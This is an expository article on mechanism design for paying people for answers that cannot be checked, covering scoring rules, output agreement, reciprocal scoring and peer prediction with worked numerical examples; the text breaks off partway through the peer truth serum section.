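# How to reward honest answers that cannot be checked: output agreement, peer prediction and the Bayesian truth serum

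## How can anyone be paid for honesty when the answer cannot be checked?

Information elicitation without verification is a field between economics and computer science that studies how to pay people for answers nobody can check. A *principal*, the person or institution with the question, wants to learn something that several *respondents* have observed or believe, such as whether a restaurant's food is good, what grade an essay deserves, or how many lives a policy would save. The principal cannot compare any answer with the truth, so the payments can depend only on the answers. Most mechanisms therefore score each respondent against a *peer*, another respondent who answered the same question or a similar one. The best known are output agreement, peer prediction and the Bayesian truth serum, which all appeared in 2004 or 2005. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann,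 2025) reviewed more than 25 mechanisms.

### Questions without an answer key

*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004), the paper that introduced peer prediction, gives four reasons why an answer may be impossible to check. There may be no objective fact, as with the "quality" of a product. The fact may be private, as when only a product's owners know how often it breaks down. The outcome may be public but depend on the answer. For example, if a member of an admissions committee can veto a candidate, that member's negative rating will never be proved wrong. Or the outcome may come too late to motivate anyone now. Lehmann adds a case in which the outcome also determines whether the reward is paid. An adviser who will be paid next quarter for estimating a firm's risk of bankruptcy does best to report zero risk, because the payment only comes if the firm survives.

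Product ratings are the standard example. Guests apply different criteria to the same hotel, so no true rating exists, and a platform would like to know the spread of opinion among its customers. Faltings (2023), in *Game-theoretic Mechanisms for Eliciting Accurate Information*, observes that ratings often form a U shape instead, because most reviews come from people who want to promote the product or vent their anger. The average customer has little reason to write a review.

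In peer grading, students mark one another's homework. A correct grade arguably exists, but the instructor could find it only by doing the marking that peer grading is meant to spare them. Academic publishing has a similar problem. According to *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), careful reviewing earns little reward, some reviewers skim or let an AI system do the work, and many criteria have no ground truth, so an editor can hardly tell a careless review from honest disagreement. Yu (2026), in *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, puts the human rankings that developers use to train language models in the same class as conference reviews.

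When people report their own behavior, they may be the only witnesses. Researchers running a drug trial, for example, do not know whether a participant drank alcohol during it. With forecasts, nobody has seen the answer yet. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, give the example of how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. Questions about the effect of a policy may never resolve, because once a government has required masks, no one can observe how many people would have died without the requirement.

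### What a flat fee buys

The obvious approach is to pay everyone the same amount and ask for the truth. A respondent then has no reason to lie, because she earns the same whatever she writes. Miller and colleagues write that a rater whom no later report can score has "no incentive to lie, but also none to tell the truth."

That indifference matters more because forming an opinion takes time. If a careful answer costs the respondent *c* and the fee is *F*, she keeps *F* − *c* if she is careful and *F* if she is careless, so for any *c* above zero, a respondent who cares only about money skips the work. Small outside motives can then decide what she writes. She may want to be kind, fear retaliation, or, in an example from *Peer Prediction without a Common Prior* (Witkowski and Parkes, 2012), worry that praise will make her favorite restaurant crowded.

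People do not always need payment to give feedback. Miller and colleagues note that eBay traders left feedback on more than half of the transactions in a large sample from 1999. They also report that staff at Slashdot, a news site where users earned "karma" points for rating comments, noticed some ratings arriving faster than anyone could have read the comments.

Airbnb ran a much larger trial of flat pay between April 2014 and May 2016. Fradkin and Holtz (2022), in *Do Incentives to Review Help the Market?*, analyzed the results for about 655,000 listings that had no reviews yet. Guests who had not written a review within about eight or nine days got a reminder by email, and for a random half of the listings the email also offered a $25 coupon for a review. The coupon raised the share of stays with a review from 24.19% to 37.05%. The average rating fell slightly, from 4.48 to 4.41 stars,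 which suggests that the coupon drew reviews from some less happy guests whom a plain reminder had missed. The paid reviews tracked the real quality of the stay less closely than the unpaid ones, and at any given star rating they were for worse stays. Some of this may reflect who answered rather than how hard they tried, since the coupon drew in more guests on cheaper trips.

### Paying for accuracy when the truth comes out

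A principal who can check answers against the truth should do so. Lehmann gives the reason: with a direct check, honesty is the best policy whatever the other respondents do, whereas payments that depend on other people's reports put the respondents into a game with one another, and they may collude. The check need not even be likely. A principal who wants beliefs about whether ten studies would replicate can pay according to the result of any replication that happens to take place, and honesty remains optimal as long as each study has some chance of one. (Spot checks, in which the principal verifies a small share of the reports, use the same fact.)

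The tool for such payments is a *proper scoring rule*: a payment for a probability forecast that is highest in expectation when the forecast is the forecaster's true belief. The rule is *strictly* proper if no other forecast does equally well. Let *p*(*i*) be the probability that the forecaster reports for outcome *i*, and let *o* be the outcome that occurs. The two most common rules are

- the logarithmic rule: *S* = ln *p*(*o*)
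- the quadratic rule: *S* = 2*p*(*o*) − Σ *p*(*i*)²

*Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) traces the quadratic rule to Brier in 1950 and the logarithmic rule at least as far back as Good in 1952.

Under the quadratic rule, a forecaster maximizes her expected score by reporting honestly. Suppose she believes *q* and reports *p*. Her expected score is 2Σ *q*(*i*)*p*(*i*) − Σ *p*(*i*)², which equals Σ *q*(*i*)² − Σ (*q*(*i*) − *p*(*i*))². Her report does not affect the first sum. The second is the squared distance between her belief and her report, which is zero only when *p* = *q*.

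Under the logarithmic rule, the expected loss from reporting *p* instead of *q* is Σ *q*(*i*) ln[*q*(*i*)/*p*(*i*)], called the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Since ln *x* is at most *x* − 1, the negative of this loss, Σ *q*(*i*) ln[*p*(*i*)/*q*(*i*)], is at most Σ *p*(*i*) − Σ *q*(*i*), which is zero because both sets of probabilities add up to one. The loss is therefore never negative, and it is again zero only when *p* = *q*.

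Not every sensible-looking payment has this property. The simplest idea would be to pay the forecaster *p*(*o*), the probability she gave to what actually happened. Take someone who believes that it will rain tomorrow with probability 0.7. Her expected payments for three possible forecasts are:

| Rule | Forecast 0.7 | Forecast 0.9 | Forecast 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, *p*(*o*) | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
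| Quadratic | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Logarithmic | −0.61 | −0.76 | −∞ |

Under the linear rule, she maximizes her expected score by pretending to be certain. Under the other two rules, exaggerating her confidence lowers her expected score, and under the logarithmic rule, claiming certainty she doesn't have lowers it to minus infinity.

The principal can multiply a proper score by any positive number, or add a constant to it, without removing the incentive to be honest. Adding a constant turns the negative logarithmic scores into positive payments. A better-informed forecaster expects a higher score, so a large enough multiplier makes the gain from doing the work exceed its cost *c*. This assumes that the forecaster wants to maximize her expected payment. Someone who dislikes risk may prefer a forecast that evens out her payments across outcomes.

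### Signals, strategies and equilibrium

A scoring rule needs an outcome, and a principal who will never see the truth can only use other people's answers instead. To explain when that can work, we need to distinguish what people know from what they say. A respondent's *signal* is what she privately observed or believes, for instance that her meal was bad. Her *report* is what she tells the principal. A *strategy* is a rule that fixes her report for every signal she might receive. With two signals and two possible reports, there are four strategies that don't involve chance: report honestly, always say "good", always say "bad", or report the opposite of her signal.

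A respondent's expectations about her peers depend on what she believed beforehand. The usual assumption is a *common prior*, a single probability distribution over everyone's signals that all respondents share before they observe anything. This is a strong assumption, and Witkowski and Parkes consider it unreasonable in practice to assume that all users hold the same beliefs about a product's quality and about how that quality leads to good and bad experiences. They designed a mechanism that does not require a common prior.

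Strategies form a *Bayes-Nash equilibrium* if no respondent, after seeing her signal and updating the prior, can raise her expected payment by changing her report while the others keep their strategies. The equilibrium is strict if any change would lower her expected payment. It is a *truthful equilibrium* if everyone reports their signal. If payments don't depend on the reports, every combination of strategies is an equilibrium, including the truthful one, but none is strict. The task is to find payments that make the truthful equilibrium strict.

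Even a strict truthful equilibrium guarantees less than a direct check, because honesty is the best strategy when everyone else is honest but may be a poor one when they are not. *Incentives for Truthful Peer Grading* (de Alfaro, Shavlovsky and Polychronopoulos, 2015) describes a university class of 83 students with 27 homework assignments. Each student graded five submissions per assignment and earned a better review grade the closer their grades were to the consensus. The first assignments were easy, and many submissions deserved full marks. Students then began to give full marks to everything, which took no time and agreed perfectly with others who did the same. By the thirteenth assignment 60% of them were doing this, and those who still graded carefully lost marks for disagreeing. The share dropped sharply when the instructor announced a penalty, but the hastily introduced procedure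 did not work and students went back to inflating grades.

### Two diners

For example, suppose two diners eat separately at a restaurant that is well run with probability 0.8 and badly run with probability 0.2. If it is well run, 90% of its meals are good; if it is badly run, 40% are. Neither diner knows how the restaurant is run, but both know these figures, which are their common prior. Given how the restaurant is run, the quality of one diner's meal is independent of the quality of the other's.

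Both meals are good with probability 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.68. The same calculation for the other combinations gives:

| | Second diner ate well | Second diner ate badly |
|---|---|---|
| First diner ate well | 0.68 | 0.12 |
| First diner ate badly | 0.12 | 0.08 |

Each diner thus has a good meal with probability 0.68 + 0.12 = 0.80. A diner who ate well expects the other to have eaten well with probability 0.68/0.80 = 0.85. For a diner who ate badly, this probability is 0.12/0.20 = 0.60. The two differ only because a good meal raises the probability that the restaurant is well run from 0.8 to 0.9, while a bad one lowers it to 0.4.

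This property, called *stochastic relevance*, means that different signals lead to different beliefs about what a peer observed. Miller and colleagues show that in their model of product reviews it fails only by coincidence. It would fail here if well-run and badly run kitchens both served good food 80% of the time, because each diner would then put the chance that the other had good food at 0.80, whatever she had eaten herself. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) states that when stochastic relevance fails, a respondent who always gives the same answer does at least as well as an honest one. Stochastic relevance does not require a truth about the food. Two people with different tastes can satisfy it if one's experience is some guide to the other's.

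A signal therefore changes what a respondent expects of other people, so a payment that depends on their reports can be worth more to her after one signal than after another. Suppose that a diner who reports "good" must buy a 70-cent ticket that pays a dollar if the other diner also reports "good", while a diner who reports "bad" buys nothing. If the other diner is honest, the ticket is worth 85 cents to someone who ate well and 60 cents to someone who ate badly. On average, the diner who ate well gains 15 cents by telling the truth, and the one who ate badly would lose 10 cents by lying. The principal doesn't need to know how good the meal was, but he does need to know the prior well enough to set a price between 60 and 85 cents. The diners also need to expect honesty of each other, because if the other diner always reports "good", the ticket is worth a dollar whatever the meal was like.

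## What do people report when they are paid for agreeing?

The simplest way to use a peer's report is to pay both respondents when their answers match. Faltings traces the first large-scale use of this idea to a computer game.

### The ESP game

In 2003, search engines inferred what a picture showed from the text around it, and the first result for "car" on Google's image search was a map of Chicago. Von Ahn and Dabbish's *Labeling Images with a Computer Game* (2004) described an online game whose players labeled pictures for free. The ESP game showed the same picture to two strangers who could not communicate. Each typed guesses until both had typed the same word, which earned them points and brought up the next picture. They had two and a half minutes and won a large bonus if they agreed on 15 pictures. Players were told to "think like each other" and were never asked to describe the picture.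 Since the partners had nothing in common but the picture, the easiest way to agree on a word was to type something about it.

Players tended to agree first on very general words, like "man" or "picture". So once a pair had agreed on a word, it became *taboo* for that picture, and later pairs had to find another. A picture could have up to six taboo words. Pairs earned more points for a match when the picture had more taboo words, according to *Games with a Purpose* (von Ahn, 2006).

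Players could also have cheated by telling everyone to type "a" for every picture. With random pairing, this scores few points unless many players do it. The server also started games only every 30 seconds, so that friends who logged in together could not count on being paired. If many players did collude, the average time to agreement would drop sharply. The operators could then pair people with recordings of earlier games, where typing "a" would score nothing.

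In four months, 13,630 people playing the ESP game produced 1,271,451 labels for 293,760 pictures. Von Ahn and Dabbish showed 20 of the pictures, with six labels each, to 15 people who had never played. On average, these people said they would use 5.1 of the six labels to describe the picture to someone who couldn't see it, and that 0.1 of the six had nothing to do with the picture. According to EduTechWiki's *ESP game* (2013), Google licensed the game in 2006 and ran its own version until September 2011.

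Accurate labels can still be uninformative. In *Rethinking the ESP Game*, Weber, Robertson and Vojnovic point out that players do best by typing obvious words, because those are the most likely to match. A language model could often predict such labels from the ones the picture already had, so they added little information.

### Paying the two diners to match

The ESP game is an example of *output agreement*, which Waggoner and Chen (2013) define in *Information Elicitation Sans Verification*. The principal chooses a distance *d* between reports and a decreasing function *h*. When the two respondents report *a* and *b*, the principal pays each of them *h*(*d*(*a*, *b*)). For single words, the distance can be 0 for a match and 1 otherwise. For numbers, it can be the difference, and for transcripts of a recording, it can be the number of letter changes needed to turn one into the other.

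Suppose the principal pays each of our two diners a dollar if their reports match. If the other diner is honest, a diner can expect:

| | Reports "good" | Reports "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| Ate well | $0.85 | $0.15 |
| Ate badly | $0.60 | $0.40 |

The diner who ate badly gains 20 cents by lying, so honesty is not an equilibrium. Two honest diners would match with probability 0.68 + 0.08 = 0.76, while two who always say "good" match every time and teach the principal nothing.

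Output agreement does not fail for every restaurant. If the restaurant were well run with probability 0.5 instead of 0.8, a diner who ate badly would expect the other to have eaten badly too with probability 0.53, and a diner who ate well would expect company with probability 0.75. Honesty would then be an equilibrium. With two possible answers, it is one whenever each diner thinks that the other probably had the same experience. The trouble starts when one answer is so popular that even people who disagree with it expect to hear it from others. Faltings gives the example of a passenger whose flight on a well-regarded airline arrives eight hours late and without her baggage. She expects other passengers to praise the airline, so she does better to praise it as well. (Higher payments for agreement on rarer answers can correct this, but the principal must then find out which answers are rare.)

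People who know more than others have the same problem. In Lehmann's example, a player recognizes the animal in a picture as an Iberian lynx but doubts that her partner will, so she types "lynx". Lehmann also mentions a possible exception that Carvalho and colleagues proposed in 2017. Many people overestimate how many others share their opinion, which psychologists call the false-consensus effect. If the diner who ate badly put the chance of another bad meal at 0.6 instead of the correct 0.4, this overestimate would lead her to tell the truth.

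### What everyone knows that everyone knows

Waggoner and Chen tried to explain why the ESP game nevertheless produced useful labels. They argue that output agreement can elicit whatever follows from *common knowledge*. A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Two players may have common knowledge that the picture shows a lynx, but they usually don't have common knowledge that it shows an Iberian lynx, even if both recognize it as one.

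The exact definition starts with a list of all possible states of the world. Each respondent's *partition* divides this list into groups of states she cannot tell apart, and she learns only which group contains the true state. The common-knowledge partition is the finest division that keeps two states together whenever at least one respondent cannot tell them apart.

Our two diners have four possible states: both ate well, only the first did, only the second did, or neither did. The first diner knows only about her own meal, so she cannot tell "both" from "only the first", or "only the second" from "neither". The second diner cannot tell "both" from "only the second", or "only the first" from "neither". These pairs link all four states, so the common-knowledge partition has only one group, and the prior is the only common knowledge about the two meals.

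Waggoner and Chen's theorem covers any question that has exactly one correct answer for any given set of beliefs. For such a question, some output agreement mechanism has a strict equilibrium in which both respondents give the answer that is correct according to their common knowledge. Each respondent can tell which group of the common-knowledge partition contains the true state, because her own partition is at least as fine. Both can therefore work out the same answer, and if both report it, the distance between their reports is zero. As long as the payment strictly falls with distance, a respondent who alone reports something else earns less.

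If we ask the diners which kind of meal the restaurant serves more often, the answer based on their common knowledge is "good". In the theorem's equilibrium, both say "good" whatever they ate. The principal gets a correct answer, but it includes nothing the diners learned from their meals.

The same proof would work for any other rule that turns common knowledge into a report, including Faltings's example of players who label every picture "horse". So the theorem shows that the correct common-knowledge answer is stable, but it doesn't show that people will settle on it. Waggoner and Chen suggest adding a trusted respondent who gives that answer and takes part in perhaps one game in a thousand, chosen at random. This may help people to expect sensible answers from each other. But if everyone else says "horse", a one-in-a-thousand chance of meeting the trusted respondent is too small to make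 "horse" a bad reply.

Output agreement has only these weak guarantees, but it requires little from the principal, who does not need to know the prior. Waggoner and Chen also prove that no mechanism can make honesty about private information strictly optimal without further assumptions. Common knowledge depends on who is playing. Von Ahn and Dabbish expected that ordinary players would label photographs of a university's professors "man" or "woman", while students there might type the professors' names. They proposed "theme rooms" for players with a special interest, such as art, who might agree on the painter and title of a picture.

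### Best replies to best replies

Respondents might start from the honest answer, work out the best reply to it, then the best reply to that, and so on, instead of going straight to the common-knowledge answer. Waggoner and Chen do not claim that people reason this way, but they use the process to test whether starting from honest answers would lead to the equilibrium in which everyone reports the common-knowledge answer. In an example with three states, it does not.

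Two respondents, Rosa and Tom, each receive a dollar if they give the same answer to a yes-or-no question. Rosa recognizes state 1 but cannot tell state 2 from state 3. Tom recognizes state 3 but cannot tell state 1 from state 2.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| True answer | yes | no | no |
| Rosa's honest report | yes | no | no |
| Tom's honest report | yes | yes | no |
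| Rosa's best reply to honest Tom | yes | yes | yes |
| Tom's best reply to that | yes | yes | yes |

As with the diners, the common-knowledge partition has a single group, and the more likely answer according to common knowledge is "no", with probability 0.60. When Tom cannot rule out state 1, he gives "yes" a probability of 0.40/0.75 = 0.53, so his honest report is "yes". In state 2 or 3, Rosa is certain that the answer is "no", but she gives state 2 a probability of 0.35/0.60 = 0.58, and in that state Tom says "yes". Her best reply is therefore to say "yes" in every state, and Tom's best reply is to do the same.

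Both respondents end up always giving the less likely answer, even in state 3, where both know for certain that it is wrong. Waggoner and Chen add that one can build more extreme cases where "no" is almost always true and both respondents almost always know it, but the same reasoning still leads both to say "yes".

The process does lead to the right answer if the question asks for a mean. In this version, each diner reports a number between 0 and 1, where 1 stands for a good meal and 0 for a bad one, and is paid 1 minus the squared difference between the two reports. A diner's best reply is then the number they expect the other to report. If the other diner honestly reports 1 or 0, the best reply is 0.85 after a good meal and 0.60 after a bad one. If the other diner instead reports 0.85 or 0.60, the best reply is 0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.60 = 0.8125 after a good meal and 0.75 after a bad one.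 As this repeats, the reports approach 0.80, the mean according to common knowledge.

This happens because every new report is an average of earlier ones. Averaging brings the two reports closer together but does not change their mean, weighted by the 80% of diners who eat well and the 20% who eat badly. That mean is still 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.80, so the two reports can only meet at 0.80. Waggoner and Chen prove the general case using a theorem Samet published in 1998.

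When the question asks for the most likely value, or mode, nothing limits how far the reports can shift. A respondent who thinks "yes" has a 53% chance reports "yes", and her report leaves out the 47% chance of "no". In the example, the true answer is "yes" 40% of the time, Tom's honest report is "yes" 75% of the time, and Rosa's best reply is always "yes". Medians have the same problem, because the median and the mode are the same when there are only two possible values.

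### Scoring against the crowd

Even when the process works, it removes what each diner privately learned. One way to keep more of that information is to compare a respondent with a whole crowd, whose combined answer may contain more information than one peer's. *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules* (Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) develops this idea for forecasts of future events. A forecaster who reports the probability *y* receives a score of 1 − (*y* − *c*)², where *c* is a *proxy* for the truth, such as an aggregate of everyone's forecasts. Her best report is the value she expects *c* to have. Honesty is therefore her best strategy if the proxy is unbiased, meaning its expected value equals the true probability. The proxy can be noisy, because the noise lowers her expected score by the same amount whatever she reports.

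A plain average of honest forecasts is often biased. Witkowski and colleagues use the example of a coin that is equally likely to land heads 80% of the time or 20% of the time. Each forecaster flips it once in private and then predicts a public flip. A forecaster who saw heads believes with probability 0.8 that the coin favors heads, so her honest forecast of heads is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. One who saw tails forecasts 0.32.

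Suppose there are many other forecasters, all honest. Their average forecast will be about 0.608 if the coin favors heads and 0.392 if it favors tails. The forecaster who saw heads expects that average to be 0.8 × 0.608 + 0.2 × 0.392, or about 0.56, so she would lower her forecast from 0.68 to 0.56. She would do the same if the principal scored her against one randomly chosen peer, so averaging alone does not remove the pull toward what everyone already believed.

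Witkowski and colleagues instead use an *extremized* mean, which pushes the average *m* away from 0.5:

*c* = *m*ᵏ / (*m*ᵏ + (1 − *m*)ᵏ)

The average is too close to 0.5 because each forecaster has seen only one flip, while the crowd has seen enough flips to identify the coin. With an exponent *k* of about 3.2, the proxy would be 0.8 or 0.2. The forecaster who saw heads would then expect it to average 0.68, which matches her own belief. But the right exponent depends on how much information the forecasters share. If they had all watched the same flip, the exponent would be 1. The principal therefore needs to know something about the respondents' information.

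Witkowski and colleagues tried the method, with an exponent of 2, on data from the Good Judgment Project, a tournament in which people forecast geopolitical events. They estimated that proxy scores on 30 questions identified the better of two forecasters with probability 0.73, compared with 0.82 for scores based on outcomes. *Proxy Scoring Enables Benchmarking LLM Forecasters Without Waiting for Outcomes* (2026) compares language models in the same way and finds that their proxy scores correlate strongly with scores based on outcomes. We can't tell from either result whether people become more honest or careful when their pay depends on a proxy. Witkowski and colleagues acknowledge that if the proxy comes from the forecasters' own reports, there are also dishonest equilibria.

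### Forecasting another group's forecast

Karger and colleagues proposed reciprocal scoring, which divides forecasters into separate groups and pays each forecaster according to how close their forecast is to another group's median. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock) recommends it for questions that nobody can score objectively, such as long-range scenarios.

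In Karger and colleagues' model, a forecaster who reports *f* has utility

*U* = −*a*(*f* − *θ*)² − *b*(*f* − *m*)² − *C*(*e*)

where *θ* is the truth, *m* is the average of the other forecasts, and *C*(*e*) is the cost of her effort *e*. The number *a* measures how much she cares about being right, and *b* is the size of the prize for predicting the others. More effort gives her more precise evidence. The model implies that she reports what her evidence indicates, and that a larger prize makes her work harder.

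The model also assumes that before anyone looks at the evidence, all values of *θ* seem equally likely. A forecaster's own evidence is then her best guess of what others have found. This was not true of our diner who ate badly, because she already knew that most meals were good. Suppose instead that forecasters share a prior expectation, and that each honest forecast gives equal weight to that expectation and the forecaster's own evidence. A forecaster's best guess of the others' average would then give only a quarter of its weight to her own evidence, so the prize would pull her toward the shared expectation.

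Karger and colleagues discuss several ways reciprocal scoring could fail, one of which is that forecasters all coordinate on a lazy answer. Suppose three people must estimate how many deaths pandemics will cause over the next century, and win a prize only if they all agree. They can say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modeling. Each answer is an equilibrium. If everyone knows that one person always does the modeling, and that modeling leads everyone to the same figure, only 500 million remains an equilibrium.

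A forecaster might also ignore something she alone knows. Karger and colleagues reply that in a large group somebody else will probably find it too. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding it, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. But one person's discovery will barely move a median unless she shares it and convinces her teammates, so Karger and colleagues want information to flow freely within teams.

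The researchers tested the incentive in June 2021 with 1,284 people, after exclusions, from Prolific, a website that recruits study participants. Each was paid $5 to answer ten questions about June 30, on subjects such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. For each quantity, they gave a median estimate and four other percentiles. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups, each with five prizes of $100. In the first group, the prizes went to the people whose forecasts came closest to the outcomes. In the reciprocal scoring group, they went to those who came closest to the forecasts of a panel of 17 "superforecasters", people who had done exceptionally well in an earlier tournament and who answered the same questions. In the control group, the researchers drew the winners at random.

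| | People | Error, median estimate | Error, all five percentiles | Minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 |
| Scored against outcomes | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 |

The figures are medians for each group, with errors scaled so that the control group's mean is zero and lower is better. On the main measure, the error of the median estimate, reciprocal scoring did better than the control (*p* = 0.001) and about as well as scoring against outcomes (*p* = 0.40). On the measure that used all five percentiles, it did worse than scoring against outcomes (*p* = 0.03). This measure adds up the squared distance of every percentile from the outcome, so a wide range raises the error even when people are right to be uncertain. That makes it hard to tell whether the reciprocal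 group had worse beliefs or just reported more of their uncertainty.

Lehmann objects that the experiment did not test reciprocal scoring as proposed, because the participants were predicting superforecasters rather than another group like their own. They may have assumed that superforecasters would be close to the truth, so that the best way to predict them was to try to be right. The superforecasters' prizes also depended on the outcomes, so they had no reason to guess what the participants would say. The study resembles proxy scoring with a trustworthy proxy, and it does not show what two similar groups would do if each had to predict the other.

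Lehmann reports that *Improving Low-Probability Judgments* (Atanasov, Consigny and colleagues, 2025) also found that proxy scoring made forecasts of unlikely events significantly more accurate than asking without an incentive, and about as accurate as scoring against outcomes. Proxy scoring suits rare events because, if an event does not happen, someone who gave it a 1% chance gets almost the same quadratic score as someone who gave it 0.1%. A good proxy could distinguish them sooner.

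Karger and colleagues used two groups of equals in a second study, which had no control group. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen experienced forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 with no new policy and under each of 13 policies or combinations of policies. Each forecaster earned more the closer they came to the other team's median. The teams ranked the policies similarly by how many lives they would save in 2020, with a rank correlation of 0.83. But the forecasters were paid for predicting each other, so their agreement is weak evidence that they were right. Their combined median forecast for deaths in 2020 with no new policy was 280,000, and the actual number was just under 379,000. In an anonymous survey afterward, 12 of 19 forecasters said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven said their reports had sometimes differed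 from their true beliefs, by 15% on average.

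## How does peer prediction correct for popular answers?

Under output agreement, a diner who had a bad meal says "good" because she expects the other diner to say it. But she puts the probability of that at 0.60, compared with 0.85 if her meal had been good. Miller and colleagues built peer prediction on this difference. The principal treats each report as a forecast of what a peer will say, and pays for the accuracy of the forecast instead of for agreement.

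### From a report to a forecast

The method has four steps:

1. Each respondent reports her signal to the principal without seeing the other reports.
2. The principal chooses a peer for each respondent.
3. He uses the common prior to calculate what someone with the reported signal would expect the peer to report.
4. He scores this forecast against the peer's actual report with a strictly proper scoring rule, and pays the respondent her score.

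In our restaurant, a report of "good" stands for the forecast that the other diner will say "good" with probability 0.85 and "bad" with probability 0.15. The squares of these probabilities add up to 0.745. Under the quadratic rule, the diner therefore earns 2 × 0.85 − 0.745 = 0.955 if the other diner says "good", and 2 × 0.15 − 0.745 = −0.445 if not. A report of "bad" stands for the probabilities 0.60 and 0.40, and the same calculation gives 0.68 and 0.28. The last two columns show what a diner can expect if the other diner is honest:

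| | Other says "good" | Other says "bad" | Expected after a good meal | Expected after a bad meal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports "good" | 0.955 | −0.445 | 0.745 | 0.395 |
| Reports "bad" | 0.68 | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.52 |

Honesty is now the best reply whether the meal was good or bad. A diner who reports "bad" even earns more if the other diner says "good" than if the other says "bad", because someone who had a bad meal still thinks the other diner probably had a good one.

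The proof that honesty is a strict equilibrium works for any number of signals. Let *g*(*y*|*x*) be the probability that a peer received signal *y*, given that the respondent received *x*. If the peer is honest, this is also the probability that the peer reports *y*. A respondent who received *x* but reports *r* submits the forecast *g*(·|*r*), while her true belief is *g*(·|*x*). An honest report makes the two equal. By stochastic relevance, any other report gives a different forecast, which has a lower expected score under a strictly proper rule. Under the quadratic rule, a lie lowers her expected score by the squared distance between the two forecasts. For the diners, this is 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.125, the difference between 0.52 and 0.395.

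The respondent only has to trust the principal's arithmetic and expect her peer to be honest, without calculating any of this herself.

The principal can also set the payments high enough to make attention worthwhile. A diner who did not notice what she ate would do best to say "good", which earns her 0.675 on average. An attentive, honest diner averages 0.8 × 0.745 + 0.2 × 0.52 = 0.70, only 0.025 more. If the payments are in dollars and she values the effort of noticing at ten cents, the principal must multiply all the payments by more than four. For respondents who dislike risk, Miller and colleagues suggest paying in lottery tickets for a single prize, since everyone prefers a higher chance of winning.

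Reviews usually arrive one at a time, and each published review changes the prior. If the first diner reports "bad", the probability that the restaurant is well run falls to 0.4. A "good" report from the next diner then stands for a forecast of 0.70 instead of 0.85, and a "bad" report for 0.45 instead of 0.60. The last reviewer has no later peer to be scored against, so the principal can hold back the final few reports until all are in and score them against one another.

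### When everyone says "good"

Honesty is not the only equilibrium. If the other diner always says "good", reporting "good" earns 0.955 and reporting "bad" earns 0.68. Two diners who always say "good" therefore earn 0.955 each, compared with an average of 0.70 for honesty, and they can ignore their food. Faltings (2023), in *Using Incentives to Obtain Truthful Information*, notes that the best-paid equilibrium of the original method is always one in which everyone gives the same answer. Honest people sometimes observe different things, and their disagreements cost them money. (Uninformative equilibria are a general problem for mechanisms that use a single question.)

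One partial remedy is to make the payments add up to zero. With at least three respondents, the principal can do this by charging each one the score that another earns. Miller and colleagues point out that the respondents then cannot all gain money by colluding. But honest diners also earn zero on average and still have to be attentive, so a group that dislikes the effort remains better off saying "good".

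The principal can also compare each report with several others. According to Faltings, he and Jurca showed that with at least three peers, the payments can make honesty the best-paid equilibrium. A simple rule for our diners illustrates why more peers help. A diner who says "good" earns a dollar if exactly two of three peers say "good", and one who says "bad" earns two dollars if exactly one of them says "good". If the peers are honest:

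| | Reports "good" | Reports "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| Ate well | $0.25 | $0.14 |
| Ate badly | $0.27 | $0.54 |

Honesty is again a strict equilibrium, and if everyone gives the same answer, nobody earns anything. This simple rule would not stop a better-organized group. Four diners could agree that one will say "good" and the other three "bad", which earns two dollars for each of those three.

### Paying more for rarer answers

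The *peer truth serum* goes back to paying for agreement but pays more when the answer is rare. *Incentives for Expressing Opinions in Online Polls* (Jurca and Faltings) proposed a version for questions with two answers, and *Incentives for Answering Hypothetical Questions* (Jurca and Faltings, 2011) extended it to any number of answers. The principal publishes the distribution *R* of the reports so far. A respondent who reports *x* earns 1/*R*(*x*) if her peer also reports *x*, and nothing otherwise.

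Suppose the published share of good meals is 0.80, the same as in the diners' prior. A match on "good" then pays 1/0.80 = 1.25, and a match on "bad" pays 1/0.20 = 5. A diner who ate badly expects 0.40 × 5 = 2 from saying "bad" and 0.60 × 1.25 = 0.75 from saying "good". A diner who ate well expects 1.06 from saying "good" and 0.75 from saying "bad". Someone who has not eaten there expects 1 whatever she says. The principal can therefore subtract 1 from every payment, so that guessing earns nothing on average.

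Faltings, Jurca and Radanovic (2017), in *Peer Truth Serum*, show that this payment measures how much a report improves the published distribution. Let each new report have a small weight *δ*. A report of *x* changes the published share of *x* from *R*(*x*) to (1 − *δ*)*R*(*x*) + *δ*, and multiplies every other share by 1 − *δ*. To judge the change, the principal takes the logarithmic score of the distribution when the "outcome" is a peer's report. If the peer also reports *x*, the score rises by

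ln[(1 − *δ*)*R*(*x*) + *δ*] − ln *R*(*x*) = ln[1 + *δ*(1/*R*(*x*) − 1)] ≈ *δ*(1/*R*(*x*) − 1)

If the peer reports anything else, the score changes by ln(1 − *δ*), or about −*δ*. Dividing both results by *δ* and adding 1 gives 1/*R*(*x*) for a match and 0 otherwise. After 99 reports, for example, the next one has a weight of 0.01. A report of "bad" raises the published share of bad meals from 20% to 20.8%, a relative increase of 4%. A report of "good" raises the share of good meals from 80% to 80.2%, a relative increase of 0.25%.

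Honesty requires the *self-predicting condition*. Let *P*(*y*) be the probability a respondent gives to a peer's having signal *y* before she observes anything, and *P*(*y*|*x*) the probability she gives it after observing *x*. The condition is

*P*(*x*|*x*)/*P*(*x*) > *P*(*y*|*x*)/*P*(*y*) for every *y* other than *x*

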